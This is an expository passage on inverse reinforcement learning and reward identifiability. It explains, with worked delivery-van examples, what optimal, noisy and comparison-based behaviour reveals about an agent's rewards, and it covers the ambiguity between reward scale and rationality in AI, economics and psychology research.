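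In Hu and colleagues' programming experiments, GDPO and GRPO averaged within 0.2 points of each other at three of the four model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest. CorrGRPO beat both at every size. CorrGRPO keeps the nominal weights within each prompt and changes only the divisor, which depends on the correlations between rewards instead of their sizes. A better algorithm can therefore get some of its benefit by changing how much each prompt counts, without altering the trade-off within any prompt.

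*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, records four failed attempts at separate normalisation. One of them failed because it ran out of memory, which isn't evidence against the idea. The paper agrees with Liu and colleagues on conditioning, advising that secondary rewards be given only when the answer is correct.

### Which weights is the observer looking for?

Suppose an auditor has the 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained using GRPO, and wants to recover the weight on length from its AIME answers. The share of over-long answers is 2.1% for a weight of 1 and 2.3% for a weight of 0.5, so it is almost useless for telling the two weights apart. The auditor could much more easily tell whether the length reward was conditioned, because the share would be 29% or more if it was.

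Assuming that the model is optimal could mislead the auditor. With equal weights, GRPO produced a model whose AIME answers were correct 50.2% of the time and too long 2.1% of the time. With the same starting model and weights, GDPO produced one whose answers were correct 53.1% of the time and too long 0.2% of the time. Since the GDPO model did better on both objectives, no positive weights make the GRPO model optimal on this test. The GRPO model's behaviour partly reflects how well the training worked.

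The auditor can still measure the effective trade-off without knowing the nominal weights. Training with GRPO and equal weights lowered accuracy on AIME by 5.2 points and the share of over-long answers by 83.5 points, a loss of about one point of accuracy for every 16 points gained in compliance with the length limit. This helps predict how the model will behave on similar questions. To check a developer's account of the training, or to learn what the developer intended, the auditor needs the nominal weights. Inferring them from behaviour would require knowing the algorithm, the normalisation and the length of training, and might still leave a wide range of possible weights.

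The effective trade-off also varies with the kind of question. On MATH, a set of easier problems, the same training cut over-long answers from 26.0% to 0.5% while accuracy rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.1%. An auditor who tested the model only on those problems would see no sign that it ever loses accuracy by being brief.

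## What does each kind of observation reveal about the reward?

Even if an auditor knew exactly how an agent's rewards lead to its behaviour and could watch it for as long as necessary, some ambiguity about the rewards would remain. How much depends on what the auditor observes. Skalse and colleagues worked this out for the main kinds of data. They found that, surprisingly, an agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its rewards than one that doesn't.

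### Watching an agent that never makes mistakes

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the costs that a controller minimises, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell gave an exact answer for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Let R list the reward for each state, and let P_a be a table of the probabilities that action a leads from each state to each other state. P_π is the same table for the actions that the policy picks. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

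$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from that state under its policy. Multiplying this list by P_a gives, for each state, the average value of the next state after action a. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the agent's own action leads to a next state at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would.

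Take a street with three stops, where the van can move one stop or stay put at each step. It always drives to stop 3 and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the values of the stops are

$$V_3 = 10R_3, \qquad V_2 = R_2 + 9R_3, \qquad V_1 = R_1 + 0.9R_2 + 8.1R_3$$

and the inequalities reduce to two conditions:

$$R_3 \ge R_2, \qquad R_1 \le 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$$

Rewards of (8, 0, 10) satisfy both, and so do rewards of (0, 9, 10). Vans with these two sets of rewards drive identically, even though the first much prefers stop 1 to stop 2 and the second has the opposite preference.

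The solutions form a *cone*, meaning that any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of any two. The rewards (0, 0, 0) are at its tip. If scale were the only ambiguity, the cone would be a single ray from the tip, but here it is a three-dimensional wedge.

Skalse and colleagues describe the same kind of set for rewards that can depend on the action and on where it leads. A reward function R′ has the same optimal actions as R if and only if we can give each state a number Ψ(s) such that

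$$\mathbb{E}[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R. The numbers Ψ(s) are the values of the states under R′. The best actions earn the full value of the state, and every other action falls short by some amount, which can be as large or small as we like. An optimal policy therefore reveals which action is best but not by how much. Turning left at the depot beats turning right by 1.62, but a difference of 0.01 or a million would produce the same driving.

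In the town with 100 states and three actions in each, the reward function contains 300 numbers. If each state has one best action, we can choose any 100 state values and any 200 positive shortfalls, one for each of the other actions. That gives 300 free choices for 300 unknowns, so the policy rules out some combinations of rewards but doesn't fix any of the rewards, or even an equation between them.

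This result assumes that the agent takes each of the actions tied for best at least some of the time. If it always breaks a tie the same way, the observer can't distinguish the tie from a strict preference. An observer learns even less from seeing only the van's journeys, without knowing its rule for junctions it never reaches. The rewards in places the van never visits can be almost anything, as long as the penalty for getting there is large enough to keep it away. For example, a quarry worth a million points is consistent with the van's journeys if the road to it carries a penalty of more than a million.

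### Watching an agent that makes mistakes

A Boltzmann-rational agent makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, so the frequency of its mistakes is a measure of the gap. If we divide the formula for one action's probability by the formula for another's and take logarithms, we get

$$\log\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = \beta\,(Q_{\text{left}} - Q_{\text{right}})$$

At the depot, with β = 1, the van turns left 83% of the time. If its rewards were twice as large, it would turn left 96% of the time. An observer who knows β can therefore work out the scale of the rewards, which would be impossible from optimal behaviour. The estimate is only as reliable as the value of β, because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling the rewards.

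The delivery agent shows how much this can add. When it never makes mistakes, its choice of Balanced puts the trade-off ratio anywhere between 0.6 and 1.67. Suppose instead that it is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so that it takes Balanced on 57.6% of trips and each of the other routes on 21.2%. Both log-ratios are then 1. Balanced has 3 units less speed than Fast and 5 more of safety, and compared with Cautious it is the other way round, so the weights satisfy

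$$-3w_1 + 5w_2 = 1, \qquad 5w_1 - 3w_2 = 1$$

The only solution is (0.5, 0.5). The same three routes now reveal both the ratio and the scale.

This works because the observer knows each route's speed and safety. If the rewards can be any numbers at all, Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves two kinds of change open: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. The same is true of an agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward function that fits such an agent, when rewards depend only on the state and the action:

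$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

We can choose the value v(s) of each state freely, and each choice of values gives exactly one reward function. In the town with 100 states, this leaves 100 free numbers instead of 300. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits an earlier version of the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

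The simplest choice is to set every v(s) to zero. With β = 1, the reward for each action is then the logarithm of its probability, so turning left at the depot has a reward of −0.18 and turning right −1.80. An agent with these rewards has no reason to look ahead, because every state has the same value, yet it behaves exactly like a van planning a delivery. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular inference methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

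Such a reward function describes what the van wants poorly, but we can still use it to answer some questions about the van. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that it gives the correct difference in return between any two policies. Shaping shifts both returns equally, so it cancels out of the difference. A health researcher could therefore estimate, without choosing a single reward function, how much worse off physicians would be by their own standards if a hospital stopped offering one treatment. The discount factor and the effects of each action must be the same as in the data, and the units of the estimate depend on β. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead picks one of the equivalent reward functions by a least-squares rule, so that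 there is a definite quantity to estimate.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows exactly which changes to the weights behaviour cannot reveal when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The agents maximise reward plus an entropy bonus over a fixed number of steps, and the states and actions can be continuous, such as positions and steering angles. The changes that behaviour cannot reveal are the same whatever the true weights are. For example, if safety and quietness always have equal values, behaviour cannot reveal how the weight is split between them. In the other directions of weight space, the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations.

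### Asking which journey is better

Developers often collect judgements instead of actions, by showing a person two journeys and asking which is better. If the person never makes a mistake, unlimited data reveal the complete ranking of the journeys, but not how much better one is than another. A ranking can't determine the reward's scale, and when chance is involved it may not even be enough to find the best policy, as with the ring road and the bridge.

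A person who makes Boltzmann-style mistakes chooses between journeys the way a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses between actions, but based on returns instead of action values. If we ask the person to compare the same two journeys many times, we can infer the difference in return from how often they prefer each one. With β = 1, a person who prefers the better journey 73% of the time values its return at 1 more than the other's, and a person who prefers it 88% of the time values it at 2 more.

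Noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones, but the extra information comes from assuming that people make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward between the options is larger. Someone who presses the wrong button on 10% of questions, however easy the questions are, reveals only a ranking of the options. Skalse and colleagues warn that many kinds of noise lack the Boltzmann property, and that their result also depends on having unlimited answers to each question.

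Comparisons reveal even more if the person can judge *fragments* of journeys, including single moves and the empty fragment, in which nothing happens. If someone prefers nothing to one street of driving 73% of the time, and β = 1, then the street has a reward of −1. Comparing each move with nothing in this way gives its reward, so noisy comparisons of fragments determine the whole reward function except for moves that can never happen. Potential shaping now affects the comparisons, because it changes the reward for a single move even though it cancels over a whole journey.

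The table lists results for one known environment. Results for a noisy agent or person hold under Boltzmann noise with a known β. "Equal-start shaping" means potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state.

| What the observer has | Scale fixed? | What else stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | No | The value of each state, the size of every gap between best and worse actions, and how reward is divided between an action's possible results |
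| Journeys of an optimal agent | No | All of the above, and nearly everything about unvisited states |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising policy | Yes | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided between an action's possible results |
| Perfect ranking of whole journeys | No | Equal-start shaping, unreachable moves and possibly more |
| Noisy comparisons of whole journeys | Yes | Equal-start shaping and unreachable moves |
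| Perfect ranking of fragments | No | Impossible moves and, in some environments, any change that keeps zero rewards at zero and single-move rewards in the same order |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Yes | Impossible moves |
| Choices between lotteries over journeys | No | Equal-start shaping and unreachable moves |

Choices between lotteries reveal the relative distances between returns, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but not the unit. They can also separate outcomes that a noisy driver's actions only reveal as an average. If a street has a queue half the time, a driver who picks it shows only how good it is on average, but someone comparing journeys with and without the queue can say whether the queue makes it bad.

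This suggests combining the two. Lotteries would show how much the queue matters relative to other things, and noisy driving would supply the scale. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together always leave less ambiguity than either does alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. They expect modest gains within a single environment, because most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity, and see more promise in observing the agent in several environments.

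### Adding routes

The delivery agent's choice between its three routes shows that its weight on speed is between 0.375 and 0.625. Suppose the agent again makes no mistakes, and the town opens a tunnel with a speed of 12 and a safety of 1. The tunnel scores 1 + 11w, which beats Balanced if w is above 6/11, or about 0.545. With its true weight of 0.5, the agent stays with Balanced, which rules out every weight above that threshold. A slow, safe route through the park then rules out the lowest weights in the same way.

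| Routes available (speed, safety) | Choice | Weight on speed | Trade-off ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | Balanced | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.6 to 1.67 |
| Also the tunnel (12, 1) | Balanced | 0.375 to 0.545 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Also the park (1, 12) | Balanced | 0.455 to 0.545 | 0.83 to 1.2 |

The agent took the same route all three times, but each refusal ruled out some of the weights it might have had. Offering a new route is informative only if some of the remaining weights would lead the agent to accept it and others would lead it to refuse. Offering a route with figures of (6, 6) or (8, 8) would not rule out any more weights, because every agent with positive weights would refuse the first and accept the second.

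*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with two grids that have the same features in different layouts. Even with unlimited feedback, the region of weights consistent with the feedback is strictly larger in one grid than in the other. A reward function learned in that less informative grid can fail in the other, while one learned in the more informative grid works in both.

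### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh considered an observer who can put an optimal agent in any environment with the same states. They asked how quickly the observer could remove all the ambiguity about the reward that experiments can remove. Their procedure has two stages.

The first is a knockout tournament to find the best state. The observer pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the agent can either stay or move to the other state in the pair. Its choices reveal the better state of each pair, and a single experiment tests all the pairs at once. With 100 states, it takes seven rounds to find the best state and another seven to find the worst.

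In the second stage, the agent chooses in each remaining state between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. The observer makes the gamble less attractive next time if the agent takes it, and more attractive if the agent stays. Each experiment halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so seven more experiments are enough to place each state within 0.01 on a scale from the worst state (0) to the best (1). This takes 21 experiments in total for 100 states and about 47 for a million, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the allowed error. The unit and the zero point remain undetermined, as they must for an agent that never makes mistakes.

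Few observers have this much control, as Amin and Singh acknowledge. They also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also value another square, y, a little less. The experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by building walls that lengthen the path to x. If the agent goes to y when x is 11 steps away and y is 4, then with γ = 0.9 and no other rewards, y is worth at least 0.9⁷ times as much as x, or about 48%.

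They tested this on grids of 100 squares, with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 elsewhere. With a single maze and a standard rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even for the best combination of maze and settings. They propose choosing each new maze to maximise the number of remaining reward functions it is guaranteed to rule out. They prove that this greedy method needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

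### Several agents with the same reward

Cao and colleagues prove that if two noisy agents have the same reward function but different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, an observer who knows both policies can usually recover the rewards up to an additive constant. The observer can determine the scale of the rewards because the agents maximise reward plus an entropy bonus of known size.

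Suppose a van can collect a tip of x now or a tip of y one step later, and every other reward is zero. With β = 1, the log-odds of taking the early tip are x − γy. If a van with γ = 0.9 takes the early tip 33% of the time, then x − 0.9y = −0.7. Tips of 2 and 3 fit, but so do tips of 0.2 and 1. If a less patient van with the same rewards and γ = 0.5 takes the early tip 62% of the time, then x − 0.5y = 0.5, and only tips of 2 and 3 fit both vans. One van's choices determine only a weighted difference between the two tips, but adding a van with a different discount factor determines each tip.

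*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that is easy to run. The unknowns are the values of the states for each agent, so two agents in a world with n states have 2n of them. The agents' policies give linear equations in these unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the equations have rank 2n − 1, which leaves one quantity undetermined. In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. In a grid of 100 squares, the reward was identifiable up to a constant when the chance of slipping was 0.4 for one agent and 0.2 for the other, and also when the agents differed only in their discount factor.

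But no number of agents is enough if part of the world is beyond their control. Suppose a van gets extra reward on sunny days. Its driving doesn't affect the weather, so the extra reward is the same under every policy, and the van drives just like one that doesn't get it. Rolland and colleagues note that economic models contain many such variables, including customer demand and stock prices.

They found two ways around this. One is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, identification required a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. Once the observer knew that the reward depended on three quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the two agents' behaviour determined the weights exactly. This also determined the constant, because no weighted sum of those features is the same everywhere.

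Their other solution is to identify the reward function only well enough to find the best policy in a new environment. In a grid where a random wind pushes the agent around, observing four agents who experienced different winds left the reward function ambiguous, but every reward function that fitted their behaviour led to the best policy under any other distribution of wind. The remaining ambiguity makes no difference in a new environment if watching another agent there wouldn't narrow down the possible reward functions any further.

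The behaviour of competing agents may also fail to identify a single reward. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) assumes that each player picks better actions more often, given how the other plays. It gives a rank condition under which the players' behaviour identifies the reward, and a method for estimating the full set of rewards consistent with that behaviour when the condition fails.

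### Deadlines

Comparing an agent's choices at different distances from a deadline can substitute for observing it in a second environment, provided the reward function stays the same. On its last move, the agent has no future to consider, so its choice probabilities depend only on the immediate rewards. One move earlier, they also depend on where each action leads.

*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient test for whether this identifies the reward up to a constant. In a grid of 25 squares with 15 moves, the reward was identifiable when a move could fail and leave the agent in place, but not when the agent could never stay put. An argument by Cao and colleagues explains why. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, an agent that has to move every time alternates between black and white whatever it does, so a bonus for black squares adds the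 same amount to every journey from a given start. If the agent sometimes stays put, it no longer alternates strictly, and the bonus affects its choices.

If the reward function can change over time, the ambiguity returns at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, reduce it by looking for an explanation with the fewest reward changes, and prove that their algorithm finds one in a reasonable time. They also consider explanations with the fewest features. Both approaches rely on assumptions about what reward functions tend to be like, which the agent's behaviour can't confirm.

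### Using an inferred reward somewhere else

Much early work on IRL ignored the ambiguity because it made no difference to the intended use. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) explains that problems appeared when researchers tried the inferred reward functions in new environments.

Skalse and colleagues prove that even a small change in the environment can be enough. Suppose a street has a queue half the time, and the true reward for driving down it is −1 with or without one. A learning algorithm that sees only a driver's choices might arrive at 21 for a clear street and −23 for a queue, which also average −1. In a new town where the queue appears only a quarter of the time, the true average is still −1, but the learned reward function gives

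$$0.75 \times 21 + 0.25 \times (-23) = 10$$

The learned function was perfect in the old town, but in the new one it would send the van down this street as often as possible. With other numbers for the two outcomes, we could have made the average −100 or any other value. By the general theorem, we can do this simultaneously for every action whose effects differ between the two environments. The theorem applies to any data computable from action values, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

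The theorem depends on the reward being able to vary with the state that an action leads to. If the street has the same reward whether or not there is a queue, no reward can be shifted between the two outcomes. Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues assume that the reward does not vary in this way, which is part of the reason their results are more positive.

It doesn't make a single environment safe to learn from, though. The earlier reward function, which gives the van the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward, fits the original behaviour perfectly. But every state would still have a value of zero if the streets led somewhere else, so an agent with these rewards would go on choosing each action with the same probability as before. If the customer moved to the other side of town, this reward function would predict that the van kept driving to the old address.

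Comparisons of whole journeys avoid the problem with the queue, because the person judging them sees whether there was a queue. But they don't cover moves that were impossible in the old town. If only the new town has a ferry, the data don't limit what reward the learned function assigns to taking it.

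## What if the observer does not know how rational the agent is?

A noisy agent's choices reveal the scale of its rewards only to an observer who already knows its inverse temperature β. An observer who doesn't know β might hope to estimate it from the same choices, but no amount of data makes this possible. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the value of every action by c. If we also divide β by c, the formula for the choice probabilities doesn't change:

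$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta}{c} \cdot c\,Q(s,a)\right) = \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$$

The probabilities depend only on the product βR. Three vans at the depot illustrate this.

| Rewards | β | Left is better by | β × difference | Turns left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × R | 10 | 0.162 | 1.62 | 83% |
| R | 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 83% |
| 10 × R | 0.1 | 16.2 | 1.62 | 83% |

The van in the top row is more careful than the one in the bottom row but has less at stake. They also behave identically at every other junction and in every other town, as long as β stays the same. The same ambiguity arises with an agent that earns an entropy bonus of unknown size.

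### What the three routes still reveal

Suppose the delivery agent takes Balanced on 57.6% of trips and each of the other routes on 21.2%, so the log-odds of Balanced over each alternative are 1. An observer who doesn't know β can still write down the two equations from before, with βw in place of w:

$$-3\beta w_1 + 5\beta w_2 = 1, \qquad 5\beta w_1 - 3\beta w_2 = 1$$

The solution is βw = (0.5, 0.5), so the two weights are equal whatever β is. Noise therefore lets the observer determine the trade-off ratio even without knowing how much noise there is.

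We still don't know how strongly the agent holds either value. The weights could be (0.5, 0.5) with β = 1, (5, 5) with β = 0.1, or (0.05, 0.05) with β = 10. If we require the weights to sum to one, β is 1. If we require the weight vector to have length one, the weights are (0.707, 0.707) and β is 0.707. Each figure for β follows from the convention we chose, so neither is a discovery about the agent.

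Suppose a second agent takes Balanced on 78.7% of trips and splits the rest evenly. Its log-odds of choosing Balanced over each alternative are 2, so βw = (1, 1). It may care twice as much as the first agent about both speed and safety, or care the same amount and choose more reliably.

### Estimating rewards and noise together

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, worked out what an observer needs in order to separate the two. They study two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players choose noisily, with a temperature τ = 1/β that the observer doesn't know. The payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ. Comparing the probabilities of the players' actions gives a set of equations

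$$X\theta = \tau y$$

where y lists the log-odds between actions and X lists the differences in features between those actions, averaged over what the opponent does. If θ and τ satisfy these equations, so do kθ and kτ for any positive k. The delivery agent's two equations have the same form, with −3, 5, 5 and −3 in X and two ones in y.

To remove the ambiguity, Virk and colleagues assume that the observer knows the length of θ, which they set to 1. They prove that the players' behaviour then determines both θ and τ if and only if two conditions hold. The matrix X must have full column rank, so that any change in the weights changes at least one payoff difference. The players must also not choose every action equally often, because such play gives no information about the payoffs. Virk and colleagues estimate θ/τ by least squares and then choose τ so that θ has length 1.

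They compared this with a standard method that takes τ as given. The true temperature was 2, each player had ten actions, and the observer saw 10,000 plays.

| Method | Temperature | Average error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Estimated | 0.12 |
| Standard | Assumed to be 1 | 0.50 |
| Standard | Assumed to be 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Standard | Assumed to be 4 | 1.04 |

Nearly all the extra error in the table's rows for half and double the true temperature is an error of scale. If the observer assumes half the true temperature, the estimate of θ is half as long as it should be, which gives an error of 0.5 for a vector of length 1 even if its direction is perfect. Assuming double the temperature makes the estimate twice as long, for an error of 1. Virk and colleagues present the table as evidence that the blind method is necessary, but that method avoided the scale error because the observer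 knew the true length of θ, which is just as hard to learn from behaviour as the temperature.

Another test varied the length the observer assumed for θ, from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The true length was 5 and the true temperature was 2. The estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the length, so an observer who assumed a length of 10 would estimate a temperature of 4. The error in the direction of θ stayed small, so the observer could still estimate the relative importance of the features even with the wrong scale.

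### One person's weights and another's

The same choice arises when a company wants to adapt a language model to an individual user. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) start with a library of models, each trained on a different reward. They show a user pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and infer how much weight the user gives each reward. They then average the models' parameters using those weights.

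In one model, the log-odds of preferring one output to another are w · d/τ, where w is the vector of objective weights, τ is the temperature, and d lists the differences between the two outputs' scores, each divided by the largest difference. The weights must sum to one, which fixes their scale. Bayesian inference then estimates the weights and temperature jointly, giving a range of plausible values for both.

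Suppose a user has log-odds of 1.5 in favour of an output that is better only on accuracy, and 0.5 in favour of one that is better only on style, with d equal to 1 in each case. Then w₁/τ = 1.5 and w₂/τ = 0.5. By convention the weights sum to one, so τ is 0.5 and the weights are (0.75, 0.25). A more decisive user, with log-odds of 3 and 1, gets the same weights and a temperature of 0.25. Under this convention, we attribute the whole difference between the two users to consistency, though the second might instead care twice as much about both accuracy and style.

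This does no harm here, because only the proportions matter when averaging models. After 100 comparisons each, simulated users preferred the personalised model to an equal average of the library in 91.7% of decided cases for summaries of radiology reports, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. In simulations where their model of how users choose was correct, Shen and colleagues' 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after only ten comparisons. These intervals were for the weights scaled by the temperature, which is the combination that choices can reveal.

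Good estimates of the weights don't guarantee the best personalised model. A simpler method used the same model of choice but made no prior assumptions about the weights or temperature. Its estimates of the weights varied more from one sample of comparisons to the next, but it often produced outputs that the simulated users liked more.

### Travellers and shoppers

Economists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In a logit model, a traveller chooses route i with probability proportional to exp(μVᵢ), where Vᵢ is the route's utility and μ is a scale parameter that corresponds to β. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, sets μ to 1 because data can't identify it, but warns that a quantity we can't identify may still exist.

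Setting μ to 1 for everyone can mislead a researcher who compares groups. Suppose we fit a logit model to commuters in two cities and get these coefficients.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one extra minute | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Effect of one extra dollar | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Value of an hour | $12 | $12 |

Each coefficient is a preference multiplied by μ. The coefficients for time and money are both half as large in City B, which could mean that commuters there care half as much about both, or that they have the same preferences but choose less predictably (a lower μ). A firm that read the coefficients as preferences might raise its prices in City B, believing that people there don't mind paying. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere, who study consumer choice, addressed this problem in 1993 with a test that checks whether two groups' coefficients are proportional before checking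 whether they are equal.

The value of an hour is a ratio of two coefficients, so μ cancels. In City A, a minute is worth 0.10/0.50 = $0.20, or $12 an hour, and the answer is the same in City B. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review that connects transport models with IRL, adds a condition from Kenneth Train's textbook on choice models. Prices must not be correlated with any relevant factor the researcher has left out. If toll roads are also more comfortable and nobody recorded comfort, people will seem less bothered by tolls than they are, and the estimated value of their time will be too high.

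Individuals within a group can also differ in scale. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) describes a dispute over how to model consumers whose estimated weights vary. Some researchers argue that much of the variation is a pure scale effect, in which one consumer's weights are all larger or smaller than another's by the same factor. They take this to mean that some consumers choose more randomly, but the choices fit equally well with those consumers caring less about every feature of the product.

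The source of the noise also matters. Tran and colleagues note that it may come from preferences the researcher can't see, limited precision or deliberate variety, and that these lead to different predictions about the effects of a change. For example, an app that always sent a traveller along the route with the highest estimated score would help someone who had been making mistakes but annoy someone who had good private reasons for each detour.

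### Enjoying rewards less, or choosing less consistently

In psychology, the same ambiguity affects research on anhedonia, the reduced response to pleasant things that often accompanies depression. Patients in these studies choose repeatedly between options and learn from the rewards. A common model updates the value Q of the chosen option after each reward r:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \varepsilon\,(\rho r - Q)$$

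Here ε is the learning rate and ρ is reward sensitivity, which is how much a given reward matters to the patient. The patient then chooses as a Boltzmann-rational agent would. If every Q starts at zero, all the learned values are proportional to ρ, so the choices depend on ρ only through the product βρ. A patient with ρ = 1 and β = 2 behaves exactly like one with ρ = 2 and β = 1.

Unlike the sensitivity ρ, the learning rate ε affects only how fast an option's value approaches its limit. Suppose an option gives a reward of 1 every time. With ρ = 2 and ε = 0.1, its value reaches 1.30 after ten tries and eventually approaches 2. Halving ε slows the rise, to 0.80 after ten tries, but the value still approaches 2. Halving ρ instead lowers the limit to 1. With enough data, an observer can therefore distinguish sensitivity from learning rate.

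*Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed behaviour from several experiments to separate reward sensitivity from learning rate. It found that major depression and severe anhedonic symptoms were associated with lower reward sensitivity, while pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, lowered the learning rate instead. Because lower reward sensitivity and less consistent choice have the same effect on behaviour in these models, the finding about depression could also mean that patients value rewards as much as anyone but choose less consistently. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* (2017), a review of such models, emphasises variability in choice as a possible reason why studies of anhedonia disagree.

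### Assuming the wrong β

Suppose an observer sees the van turn left 83% of the time and wrongly assumes that β is 2. The observer concludes that left is better by 0.81, half the true difference of 1.62. Every other estimated difference is also half its true size, so the observer still ranks all policies correctly.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, if an observer models an agent as Boltzmann-rational, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward function. This holds even if the true β differs from one reward function to another, as it would if agents with more at stake took more care. Any other error in the behavioural model can lead the observer to rank policies incorrectly for at least some reward functions. Likewise, if the observer models the agent as having an entropy bonus, only an error about the size of the bonus is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies. If the observer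 assumes that the agent never makes mistakes, no error in the model has this guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't hold if β varies from one decision to another. Suppose an agent gives speed and safety equal weights of 0.5, but has β = 1 when only speed is at stake and β = 2 when only safety is. If two routes differ only by one unit of speed, it picks the faster one 62% of the time; if they differ only by one unit of safety, it picks the safer one 73% of the time. The log-odds are 0.5 and 1, so an observer who assumes a constant β will wrongly conclude that safety matters twice as much as speed, even though the earlier changes of scale left this trade-off ratio unchanged.

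Mistakes about the discount factor or the effects of actions aren't covered either. If an agent with γ = 0.5 is indifferent between a tip of 5 now and a tip of 10 one step later, an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 will infer that the early tip is worth 9 to the agent. An assistant that used this estimate with the correct discount factor would always take the early tip.

Skalse and Abate also explain why scale and noise are so hard to separate. Suppose an agent's behaviour changes smoothly as its rewards change, but stays the same when we multiply all the rewards by a positive number. If we keep dividing its rewards by ten, its behaviour must stay the same, but it must also get closer to what the agent would do if every reward were zero. The agent therefore behaves as though every reward were zero, whatever its rewards are. An agent that does respond to its rewards, and responds smoothly, must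 therefore respond to their scale, so some feature of its decision-making can usually imitate a change of scale.

Very small rewards also make an observer's conclusions sensitive to small errors. With β = 1, an agent that values left at 0.01 more than right turns left 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference turns left 49.75% of the time. A slight habit of turning left would therefore be enough to make an agent that prefers right appear to prefer left. Skalse and Abate prove that, under each of the standard behavioural models, a small error in the policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function.

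### Mistakes that aren't noise

People's mistakes often follow a pattern. Suppose a driver wrongly believes that the bridge is closed and takes the ring road on 99 days out of 100. An observer who assumes random mistakes with β = 1 will infer that the ring road's reward for the driver is 4.6 higher than the bridge's, even if the driver prefers the bridge. More days of the same behaviour will make the observer more confident in this inference.

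The observer could try to infer the agent's way of making decisions along with its rewards. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), ask whether this is possible. They call a decision procedure a *planner*, which is any function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and confusion. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

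The delivery agent that always takes Balanced fits many such pairs.

| Planner | Reward function | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the route with the highest score | Weights of 0.5 on speed and safety | It values both and chooses well |
| Takes the route with the lowest score | Weights of −0.5 on speed and safety | It dislikes both and always chooses worst |
| Takes Balanced whatever the rewards | Zero everywhere | It wants nothing and acts from habit |
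| Takes the route with the highest score | 1 for Balanced, 0 for the others | It wants to take Balanced for its own sake |
| Takes Balanced whatever the rewards | Speed only | It wants speed but can't break its habit |

The last row shows how to prove the general result. A planner is allowed to ignore its input, so for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about learning without prior assumptions. They also compare it to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

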